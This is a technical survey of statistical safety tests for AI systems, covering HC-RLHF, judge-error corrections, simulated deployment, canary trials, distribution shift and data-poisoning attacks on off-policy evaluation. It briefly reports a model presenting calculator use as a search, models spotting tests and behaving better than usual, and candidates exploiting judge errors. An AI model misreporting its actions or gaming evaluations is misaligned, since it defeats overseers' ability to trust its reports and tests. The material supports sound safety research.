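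The main case is a language model that answers single prompts. The developer can generate its answers without showing them to users, so even a dangerous answer does no damage. The model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a 200-token answer is an episode with 200 steps. If the test judged a new model by an old model's answers, each weight would be a product of 200 ratios. Even if the squared ratio averaged only 1.05 per token, the mean squared weight would be about 17,000, and 4,000 stored answers would have an effective sample size of 0.2.

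The algorithm draws held-out prompts, has the candidate model answer each one once, and scores the answers. Each answer yields one number, so the dependence between its tokens doesn't matter, and the numbers are independent if the prompts are. The test works the same way even though reinforcement learning produced the model. However, nobody can label the answers until the candidate writes them. Every new candidate therefore needs thousands of new judgments, so developers often use another model to make them.

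### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to earn higher predicted rewards. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. They initially wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Their method doesn't guarantee that the finished chatbot meets the limit.

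Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a safety test. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into selection data and safety data. During training, it maximizes the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, subject to the constraint

mean cost + K · s ≤ τ

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and τ is the limit on the average cost. The factor K is

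K = 4 · t(1−δ, B−1) / √B + 2 · t(1−δ, n−1) / √n

where B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the number of safety prompts. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

This constraint is deliberately stricter than the safety test. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 safety prompts and a batch of 128 answers, K is about 0.50, so the average cost has to be about half a standard deviation below the limit, compared with only 0.02 standard deviations in the test. Most of the extra strictness comes from the small batch, so more safety data would barely reduce it.

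After training, the candidate answers the safety prompts and the cost model scores each answer. The test subtracts τ from the scores and computes the t bound. The candidate passes if this bound is at most zero. If the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the developer can keep the base model. The published pseudocode omits the subtraction of τ, which would make the test too lenient whenever τ is negative.

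The guarantee is quasi-Seldonian because it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's bound, which requires costs with a known range. Both versions assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test.

### Thirty trials without a failure

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small language models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B) with HC-RLHF and, for comparison, with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. GPT-4o mini compared the two Llama versions on 100 new prompts. For harmlessness, it rated the HC-RLHF answer better 46 times and the Safe RLHF answer better 29 times, with 25 ties. For helpfulness, it rated HC-RLHF better 55 times and Safe RLHF better 30 times, so the stricter constraint did not make the answers less useful.

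A test of HC-RLHF's guarantee ran the algorithm 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with δ = 0.1 and a cost limit of zero. Each run used 1,000 training points resampled from the same data, and a large held-out set showed whether the result was within the limit. None of the runs returned an unsafe model.

If the 30 runs were independent, the absence of failures puts the 95% upper limit on the failure probability at 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. Thirty runs could not have supported a much stronger claim, because an algorithm that fails 5% of the time would still get through 30 runs without a failure about 21% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 5% with the same confidence takes 59 runs without a failure. The runs also drew on one collection of data, so they probably varied less than 30 newly collected data sets would.

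Every candidate passed the safety test, so releasing them untested would have produced the same perfect record. The experiment is therefore evidence that the strict training constraint produces candidates within the limit. It does not show how often the test would wrongly approve a candidate just above the limit.

In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tried cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, using Llama3.2-3B with 72,000 training points and 4,000 held out for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran a single trial, which they acknowledge is not enough to estimate a failure rate. If failures were independent, a method that failed 10% of the time at each limit would still meet all five in 59% of such experiments.

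### Cost scores and actual harm

HC-RLHF's guarantee limits the average output of a learned cost model, which can differ from harm in several ways.

A chatbot can pass a test on average cost even if it occasionally gives severely harmful answers. Suppose 98% of its answers have a cost of −5 and 2% have a cost of 20. The average is −4.5, and with 4,000 safety prompts the margin is 0.07, so the chatbot passes a test that limits the average cost to −4. The user could instead record 1 for each answer with a cost above zero and 0 for the rest. On the same answers, the upper bound on the share of harmful ones would be 2.3%, so the chatbot would fail a test with a 1% limit.

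Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, also argue that limits on average cost do not account for rare catastrophes. Their training method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's answers and those of a reference model's answers, then compares them rank by rank. It adds up the gaps wherever the new model's cost is lower and requires the total to reach a minimum. RAD's answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful. But ranks where the new model's cost is higher do not reduce the total. If every answer of the reference model had a cost of 0, RAD would count the 98% of answers from the chatbot in the example that cost less and ignore the 2% that cost 20. Users can reduce this problem by giving the highest costs more weight. RAD is a training objective, so a high-confidence guarantee would still require a safety test.

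The cost model's zero point is another weakness. HC-RLHF trains the cost model only on comparisons, using the formula

Pr(answer 1 is more harmful than answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are the two costs. Adding 10 to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged, so the cost model fits the comparisons equally well, but a chatbot with an average cost of −5 now has an average of 5 and fails. Dai and colleagues fixed the zero point by also training the cost model to give positive scores to answers that people had labeled harmful and negative scores to the others. HC-RLHF drops this part of the training, so a limit of 0 or −12 has no definite meaning in terms of harm. A relative constraint would avoid the problem, because the added constant cancels when the test subtracts the current model's cost from the candidate's.

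HC-RLHF also uses the same cost model for training and testing. Held-out prompts protect against a lucky choice of prompts but not against errors in the cost model. Suppose the cost model gives low costs to dangerous instructions that begin with a warning. Training will then teach the chatbot to add warnings, and its answers to the safety prompts will also receive low costs. Testing on more prompts will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Such errors can be common. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a human expert checked 786 answers that a learned cost model had classified as safe and found 72 of them (9%) unsafe.

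### Correcting for an unreliable judge

A test can allow for the judge's errors if people label some of the answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a language model to judge a large set of answers and human labels to measure how reliable the judge is. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the limit on the true harm rate is α, then the judge flags the answers of a chatbot exactly at that limit at the rate

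α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

The test approves a chatbot only if its observed rate of flagged answers is below α′ by at least

z · √( α′(1−α′)/n_J + α² · TPR(1−TPR)/n₁ + (1−α)² · FPR(1−FPR)/n₀ )

where n_J is the number of answers that the judge scored, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people labeled, and z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The last two terms account for uncertainty about the judge.

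Suppose the limit is 5%, the judge scores 10,000 answers, and people label 1,000, of which 50 are harmful. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Then α′ is 9.25% and the margin is 1.25 points, so the judge may flag at most 8.0% of the answers, which corresponds to a true harm rate of about 3.5%. If the test used only the 1,000 human labels, a chatbot could pass with an observed harm rate of up to 3.9%, so adding the judge's 10,000 scores makes the test worse. With an FPR of 1%, chatbots could pass the judge-based test with a harm rate of up to about 4.2%, and the judge would be worth using. A judge therefore needs a very low false positive rate when harms are rare.

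The guarantee is approximate, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate when failures are rare. The human-labeled answers should also come from the candidate, because a judge that was reliable for an earlier model may be much less reliable for a candidate that learned to exploit the judge's errors.

### Answers that are harmful once in thousands

The same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five language models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A single harmful answer in 10,000 was enough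 for a request to count, so the 74% is not a harm rate. But the experiment shows why a safety test should sample answers the same way the deployed model does. One answer per prompt then gives an unbiased estimate of the average harm rate.

Estimating the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt takes many samples when such answers are rare, and importance weights can reduce that number. Here the evaluator can choose the behavior policy. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change with importance weights. To keep the weights manageable, they mixed the two versions' token probabilities and could switch back to the original model partway through an answer, after which the ratio for every token is 1. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates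 from ordinary sampling. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

These are estimates rather than upper bounds, and they could miss harmful answers that the altered version rarely gives. One remedy would be to draw each complete answer from the original or the altered version with equal probability. Each answer's weight is then its probability under the original version divided by the average of its probabilities under the two versions. This weight can never exceed 2, so exact bounds that require a known range apply.

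*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches for likely harmful answers to a given prompt and computes lower bounds on the probability of harm, even when that probability is extremely small. A lower bound can prove that the probability exceeds a limit, but approving a model requires an upper bound to show that the probability stays within it.

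### Simulators and replayed conversations

If a candidate's actions would affect the outside world, developers can run it in a simulator. This also removes the need for importance weights, but the test then certifies only how the candidate behaves in the simulator.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a simulator made from real conversations. OpenAI removes the old model's answer from a recent conversation, has the candidate model write a new one, and uses automated graders to look for misbehavior. The accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, covers about 1.3 million conversations and compares the predicted rates of misbehavior with the rates after release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases across several releases, the rate of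 a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. A confidence bound would not have prevented this error. If the simulation had produced 5 cases in 300,000 answers, the exact 95% upper bound would have been 3.5 per 100,000. The model would have passed a test with a limit of 10 per 100,000, even though its actual rate was more than three times that.

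To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on real conversations between users and GPT-5.4. Any remaining difference from the actual rates had to come from the simulated environment, which accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5, because users had different conversations with the new model than with the old one.

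A test also loses its value if the candidate recognizes it and behaves better than usual. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations. By this measure, at least, the simulated conversations were realistic.

Replays can miss harmful sequences of events that have not happened yet. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (2025) examines a system that assigns customers' virtual machines to servers. Replaying three days of requests, with millions per day, underestimated the risk of poor performance because many plausible but harmful orders of requests did not occur on those days. If harm depends on the order of requests over a whole day, three days provide only three data points.

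### Small trial deployments

A trial deployment uses the real environment, so it avoids the errors of a simulator. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a typical trial, called a canary, in which the new model handles perhaps 10% of live traffic and the old one handles the rest. If the new model's results are at least as good over a monitoring period, it takes over all the traffic. If they get worse, the system automatically returns to the old model.

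This rule is weaker than a safety test because it ignores uncertainty. Suppose the old model causes harm in 1% of episodes and the new one in 1.2%. In a trial with 1,000 episodes for the new model and 9,000 for the old one, the new model's observed harm rate would be no higher than the old model's roughly 30% of the time. A safety test would require an upper bound on the increase in harm to be at most zero. The system must also assign episodes to the two models at random, since a new model that gets the easier cases will look safer than it is.

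The trial itself can do harm. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of episodes are harmful takes about 3,000 episodes without any harm. If the true rate is 1%, the first harmful episode will come after about 100 episodes on average, and the operator can stop there. But if harm takes weeks to detect, the trial may have caused about 30 harmful episodes by then. Returning to the old model also doesn't undo a payment or restore a deleted file. Trial deployments are therefore best suited to harms that are minor, reversible and quick to detect.

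Developers can reduce the risk by starting in "shadow" mode, in which the new system receives live inputs but its outputs have no effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends evidence from both shadow and canary trials before giving a new scheduling system more authority. This is partly because historical records omit tasks that operators diverted or rejected, and partly because only a live trial can reveal whether a new model changes how reviewers behave and what work people submit.

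Prinster and colleagues' cap on policy changes lets trials start gradually. It keeps the first trial policy close to a safe one, and the trial then provides data for a larger change.

An operator who monitors a trial continuously also needs bounds that stay valid at every check. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) provides such bounds for language models that keep learning during deployment. The system acts only when a score exceeds a threshold, and runs a betting-style test for each possible threshold. At every point, the share of harmful results among its actions is at most α plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of actions.

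### Agents that take many steps

AI agents that write code, send emails or make purchases are harder to test than chatbots because their actions change what happens next. A recorded conversation can supply everything before the new agent's first action, but the user's next recorded reply was a response to the old agent and may make no sense as a response to the new one. Similarly, a log can supply a file's contents if the new agent opens the same file in the same state, but not the result of a command that the old agent never ran.

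Developers can run some tasks in an isolated copy of the environment, such as a copy of a code repository. For other tools, OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the results, partly because repeating old tasks with live tools could be dangerous. It tested this method on 120,000 records of its employees using coding agents. The second model had access to the original record, the repository as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results and some read-only tools. A classifier distinguished real records from simulated ones little better than chance, and the rates of misbehavior in simulations of GPT-5.4 were close to those in the real records. Such a safety test still depends on how well the second model predicts the consequences of harmful actions, which may be rare in its data.

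The independent unit is usually a whole task that starts from a fresh state. If the agent remembers earlier tasks, or several agents work on the same files, one mistake can affect many tasks, so the test has to count all the connected tasks as one episode.

Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent evidence about new tasks either. Suppose an agent completes 100 different tasks 30 times each without doing harm. If all 3,000 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.1%. But the agent may do harm every time on some other tasks, and with only 100 tasks tested, the 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks is 3%.

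A safety test needs many episodes when harms are rare, even if it runs the candidate policy itself. The table shows how many independent episodes an exact test needs at δ = 0.05.

| Limit on the share of harmful episodes | Episodes needed if none is harmful | Episodes needed if one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
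| 1 in 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 950,000 |

These numbers don't depend on episode length or on how much the candidate differs from the old agent. But a candidate has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. An agent with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would complete 3,000 episodes without harm only 22% of the time. OpenAI says its conversation simulator cannot be expected to measure misbehavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends targeted attacks by human testers for rarer risks. Such attacks can find dangerous behavior, but they don't show how often it occurs in normal use.

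Tests on short tasks can also miss damage that an agent does only after hours of work. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a long-running model after several incidents, and concluded that evaluations should match the length of real tasks. It then developed new tests from the failures it had observed. Those tests help find and fix problems, but they oversample known failures, so their harm rate doesn't estimate the rate in deployment.

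Several recent methods limit harm per action instead of per task. *CORA* (2026) limits the expected rate of harmful actions by an agent that operates a phone's interface, and lets the agent abstain from risky actions. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) gives a similar guarantee on the expected loss when language models balance competing goals. Neither guarantee directly limits the share of long tasks in which something goes wrong.

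Averaging over an agent's actions can also hide the most dangerous errors. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) points out that text from an untrusted source may reasonably influence the body of an email but should never determine its recipient. Suppose 2% of the values an agent enters into its tools are email recipients, and the limit allows 2% of all values to be wrong. The agent could then send every email to the wrong person and still meet the limit. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for each type of value. Types that appear often enough get their own guarantee, while the method pools the rarest types because they have too few examples to test separately.

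## When deployment differs from the data

A safety test shows that a model is safe under the conditions that produced its safety data. Those conditions may change after release, and the data may contain mistakes or forged records. These problems usually don't widen the confidence interval, so the test can approve an unsafe model without warning. They affect both classifiers and policies, but a small error in a policy's data can have a much larger effect because the importance weight may multiply it at every step.

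### A changing population

Suppose a diagnostic classifier makes harmful errors on 2% of younger patients and 8% of older ones, and 80% of the patients in the safety data are younger. Its overall error rate is 3.2%. With 4,000 safety points, the t bound is about 3.7%, so the classifier passes a test with a 5% limit. If older patients later make up 60% of patients, the same classifier's error rate rises to 5.6%.

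Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) extended Seldonian classification to this situation in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. They assume that the groups' shares of the population may change, but the distribution of inputs and correct answers within each group stays the same. The groups that change in size don't have to be the ones a fairness constraint protects.

The Shifty algorithm gives each data point a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share. If the constraint covers only some cases, such as people who did not repay a loan, the shares are calculated among those cases only. In the example, younger patients get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and older ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 3 × 8% = 5.6%, which is correct for the new population. These are importance weights, but each is a single ratio, so they don't grow exponentially.

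Users who don't know the new shares can specify a range for each group. Shifty then searches the range for the mixture with the highest upper bound and releases the classifier only if that bound is within the limit. If older patients could make up 20% to 40% of the total, the worst-case error rate is 4.4%. The classifier fails with 4,000 safety points, where the upper bound is 5.1%, but passes with 10,000, where the bound is 4.8%.

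The main experiments in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with fairness constraints on race and a change in the proportions of men and women. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms satisfied the constraints before the change but often violated them afterwards. Shifty's failure rate stayed below 5%, and it needed slightly more data to return a classifier reliably. But 25 trials per data size were too few to confirm a failure rate that low. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments with the original code. Their results supported the fairness guarantee but did not confirm that it came without a loss of accuracy.

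Shifty's guarantee fails if the true shares fall outside the user's range or if something changes within a group. For example, a new variant of the disease might raise the error rate among older patients from 8% to 12%, and reweighting old records would not reveal this. The hospital would need newly labeled cases. It could use them to test any classifier, including one it has never deployed.

### A changing environment

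Importance weights correct for the different actions and situations that a new policy brings about within each episode, but not for changes in the environment itself. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the weight only if they are the same in the data and after release. Otherwise, the correct weight is

w(H) · p_new(H) / p_old(H)

where p(H) is the product of all the environment's factors in the episode's probability. Nobody knows the second ratio in most applications. Even a policy identical to the old one, for which every w(H) is 1, can become unsafe if patients start responding differently to a drug.

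Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, point out that past data provide no information about future performance if the environment can change arbitrarily. They show that the assumption that its probabilities change only slightly between episodes is too weak to be useful. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the probabilities of the next state change by a total of at most 0.001 per episode. The expected return could still change by 9.9 per episode. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so after about twenty episodes nearly any value would be possible.

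They therefore make an assumption about performance itself. For every policy, the expected return in episode i must follow a smooth curve

J(i) = c₁ f₁(i) + c₂ f₂(i) + … + c_d f_d(i)

where the user chooses the functions f, such as sines and cosines of different frequencies, and the algorithm estimates the coefficients c. An ordinary safety test is the special case with a single constant function. The assumption rules out sudden jumps, for example when a robot is damaged. It also requires that the causes of change lie outside the policy's control.

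Their algorithm, SPIN, computes a per-decision importance-weighted return for each past episode, fits the curve to these returns, and extends it to a future episode. To estimate how much this forecast could vary, it uses a "wild bootstrap," which repeatedly flips the signs of the deviations from the fitted curve at random, adds them back to the curve, and fits a new one. The current policy's future return is also unknown, so SPIN computes an upper bound for that policy and a lower bound for the candidate, each at δ/2. It releases the candidate only if the candidate's lower bound is higher than the current policy's upper bound. The coverage of these bounds approaches the chosen level as episodes accumulate, so the guarantee is approximate.

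Forecasting also takes more data than estimating an average. If the trend is a straight line and all episodes are equally noisy, the margin for the next episode is twice as wide as the margin for an average over the same data. If the forecast is for a point further ahead, by half the length of the period the data cover, the margin is 3.6 times as wide, so matching the precision of the average takes 13 times as many episodes.

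Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests changed in seasonal cycles. The table shows how often each method released a policy worse than the current one, with δ = 0.05.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
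| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no change did worst when change was slow. Fast change made the returns vary more, which widened the test's confidence intervals and led it to keep the current policy more often. SPIN's failure rate was slightly above 5% at the two highest speeds of change. SPIN also reuses safety data between tests, which further weakens the guarantee. In a diabetes simulation where performance did not exactly follow a smooth curve, SPIN's failure rate was still near 5%.

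A policy can also cause lasting changes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that gets a return of 8 a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors and lowers the next day's return for both. Running is better than walking on any given day, but if each day of running lowers returns by 1%, then after 23 days of running the robot gets less than it did by walking at the start. If the data come from a robot that always ran, the estimated returns for walking also decline, and a method like SPIN would wrongly forecast that the decline will continue if the robot switches to walking.

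Ordinary importance weights don't account for this effect because it extends beyond a single episode. The 2023 paper's algorithm, OPEN, uses weights first to estimate what the new policy would have earned in each past episode, and then to estimate how its performance would have changed if it had been running. This requires some episodes in which the old policy acted as the new one would. It also requires that the rule governing changes in performance stays fixed, and that a policy's past performance is enough to predict its next performance.

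*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) extends SPIN's kind of forecast from the average return to the whole distribution of returns, which matters if the user wants to limit rare disasters. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) argued that a trend fitted to past periods often extrapolates badly, so their estimator for one-step decisions relies on recurring patterns. To predict a policy's value next Saturday, for instance, it can give past Saturdays a weight of 7 and other days a weight of 0, while a reward model adjusts for other differences between past and future. This handles abrupt changes between weekdays and weekends, but the weighted part of the estimate uses only one seventh of the data. A safety test would also need a confidence bound that allows for errors in the reward model.

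### Wrong action probabilities

An importance weight divides by the recorded probability of every action in the episode. If each recorded probability is 5% too low, such as 0.475 instead of 0.5, each ratio is 1/0.95 times too large. Over 20 steps, the weight is (1/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.8, times too large. A policy that is safe in only 35% of episodes would then be estimated, on average, to be safe in 98%. If the probabilities were 5% too high, a policy that is always safe would be estimated, on average, to be safe in only 38% of episodes.

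*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves an upper bound on the error of importance sampling in terms of the relative error in these probabilities, and the bound grows exponentially with the horizon. The main danger is errors that are consistently in the same direction. If each probability were equally likely to be 5% too high or 5% too low, independently of the others, the weight after 20 steps would be only about 5% too large on average.

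The average weight should be 1, but an average of 2.8 could occur by chance even with a perfect log. When the old policy picks A with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.9, the average weight of 4,000 twenty-step episodes has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Long episodes therefore make errors in the log both more harmful and harder to detect. Tests on labeled data do not multiply errors in this way, so if 1% of the labels are wrong, a classifier's measured error rate is off by at most one percentage point.

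Many organizations never recorded the probabilities with which they chose past actions and have to estimate them. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that the accuracy of the evaluation depends on calibration, meaning that actions with an estimated probability of 20% should occur 20% of the time. In a simple navigation problem, poorly calibrated models led to highly inaccurate evaluations. On a medical problem, estimating the probabilities from the most similar recorded cases gave better calibration than the parametric models and led to better evaluations.

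Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the old policy's action probabilities from the same episodes, rather than using the true ones, often reduced the mean squared error. If the old policy picks A half the time but A happens to make up 53% of the data, dividing by 0.53 rather than 0.5 corrects for the excess. However, every weight then depends on all the episodes, so the weighted returns lack the independence that exact bounds require.

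*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calibrates estimated weights after fitting them. This reduced the average error in a policy's estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a standard collection of test problems, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on CartPole, a balancing task. As with other estimated weights, an exact test would still need a bound on the remaining errors.

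### Causes missing from the record

The log can also be misleading when its probabilities are correct on average. Suppose half of a doctor's patients are frail, but the files don't mention it. The doctor gives a drug to 20% of frail patients and 80% of the others, and the drug harms 10% of the frail patients who take it and 2% of the others who do. The log would show harm in about 3.6% of treated patients, but giving the drug to everyone would harm 6%.

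In the files, the doctor uses the drug half the time, so each treated patient gets a weight of 2. Treated patients who were harmed make up 0.5 × 0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.8 × 2% = 1.8% of all patients, which gives an estimated harm rate of 3.6%. With enough data, the new policy would pass a test that limits the harm rate to 5%. The average weight is exactly 1, so checking it would not help detect a problem. A learned model that treats the recorded state as complete, like the one in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, would also estimate 3.6%.

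Hidden causes don't create this problem for a classifier if every case has a known answer. An unrecorded illness may make predictions less accurate, but the errors will appear in the safety data. In reinforcement learning, the surest remedy is to have a computer choose the actions at random with recorded probabilities, as the insulin calculator did, so that nothing outside the record can influence the choice.

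When only old records are available, sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. In one common version, the user sets a number Γ of at least 1 and assumes that knowing the hidden cause would multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ. In the example, the recorded odds are 1 to 1, so a treated patient's true weight lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. The highest possible harm rate is 1.8% × (1 + Γ).

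| Assumed limit Γ | Possible harm rates |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 3.0% to 4.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% to 9.0% |
| No limit | 1.8% to 51.8% |

These ranges leave out sampling error, which a safety test would have to add. The policy could pass only if the user assumes that Γ is below about 1.8. The true value is 4, because the doctor's odds are 1 to 4 for frail patients and 4 to 1 for the others. The user can't learn this from the data, so they have to choose Γ using medical knowledge.

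The range in the last row doesn't depend on any assumption about the doctor, and its upper end treats every untreated patient as someone the drug would have harmed. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that such bounds, which go back to Charles Manski, are credible but can be very conservative. It develops bounds for sequences of decisions, and these also remain valid under any hidden influence.

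The uncertainty can multiply over many decisions, as errors in the log do. If Γ is 1.5 and the recorded probability is 0.5 at each step, the true ratio can be 1.25 times the calculated one, and over 20 steps the weight could be up to 87 times too small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes tighter limits that use ratios of state frequencies and assume that the hidden variable does not carry over from one step to the next. That assumption would be wrong here because a patient's frailty persists. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an evaluation only if the range of possible values is narrow, and otherwise collecting data that resolve the hidden influence.

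### False episodes

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, examined what happens when some of the safety data are false. Their attacker knows the data, both policies and every detail of the test, and adds k invented episodes so that a policy worse than the current one will pass. A broken sensor or a misread medical note can also produce false episodes, and a test that withstands this worst-case attacker will also withstand such accidents.

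They measure security by a number α, the most that the attacker can raise the lower bound on the policy's return. A test would be safe from the attack if it required a lower bound at least α above the current policy's return. The best attack is to add k copies of the episode with the largest possible weight, i*, and the highest return, 1. For ordinary importance sampling with Hoeffding's bound and n real episodes, this gives

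α = i* · [ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) − √( ln(1/δ) / (2(n + k)) ) + k/(n + k) ]

Almost all of the increase comes from the last term, the false episodes' share of the data. Nobody can reliably filter these episodes out, because the environment's probabilities are unknown and a real episode with a huge weight looks the same as a false one.

For the earlier example with actions A and B, the table shows how far this attack can raise an estimate based on 1,500 real episodes by adding one false episode of only A's. The true value must lie between 0 and 1.

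| Estimate | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average, as for a classifier | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.24 | 85 |
| Self-normalized, if the real weights average 1 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, with values cut off at 40 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In supervised learning, changing one of n data points can move an average by at most b/n, where b is the range of the recorded numbers. Suppose a classifier makes harmful errors on 6% of 4,000 safety points. An attacker would have to hide 118 of its 240 errors to get it past a Hoeffding test with a 5% limit.

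Ozisik and Thomas tested the attack on a three-by-three grid and a diabetes simulation, using 1,500 real episodes for each. In the diabetes problem, each episode is again a single random choice of insulin settings. On the grid, the unsafe policy's return was 0.728, compared with 0.797 for the current policy. In the diabetes problem, it was 0.145, compared with 0.218. With self-normalized importance sampling, one false episode was enough to get the unsafe policy approved on either problem. With ordinary importance sampling, it took 49 false episodes, or 3.2% of the enlarged data set.

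The number 49 follows from Hoeffding's formula. When i* is very large, k false episodes raise the mean by about i* · k/(n + k), while the margin is i* · √( ln(1/δ) / (2(n + k)) ). With 1,500 real episodes and δ = 0.05, the increase first exceeds the margin at k = 49, however large i* is. Ordinary importance sampling withstood more false episodes only because its bound was so loose that it would have rejected good policies too, and Ozisik and Thomas warn against concluding that it is more secure. A tighter bound can remove this protection. In the 20-step example, one false episode would push Gaffke's lower bound above 4, although no rate can exceed 1. An attacker could get a plausible result by picking a less extreme episode.

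Their more robust algorithm, Panacea, caps every weight at a cutoff c. The user chooses an acceptable α and an upper limit on the number of false episodes, and the algorithm replaces i* with c in the formula above and solves for c. With 1,500 real episodes, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the cutoff is about 148 for one false episode, 15 for ten and 3 for fifty. Protecting against many false episodes therefore removes much of the evidence for good policies that differ from the old one.

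With ordinary importance sampling and α = 0.1, Panacea withstood up to 150 false episodes on both problems. With α = 5, it failed at 50 false episodes on the grid and 49 in the diabetes problem, so it offered almost no protection. With self-normalized importance sampling and α = 0.01, it never failed on the grid, and it took 65 false episodes instead of one to make it fail in the diabetes problem. These experiments gave Panacea the exact number of false episodes, which users would have to estimate. If they underestimate it, the guarantee no longer holds.

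Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) later found similar weaknesses in other evaluation methods. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, they altered existing data slightly instead of adding episodes, which caused large errors in many of the methods they tested.

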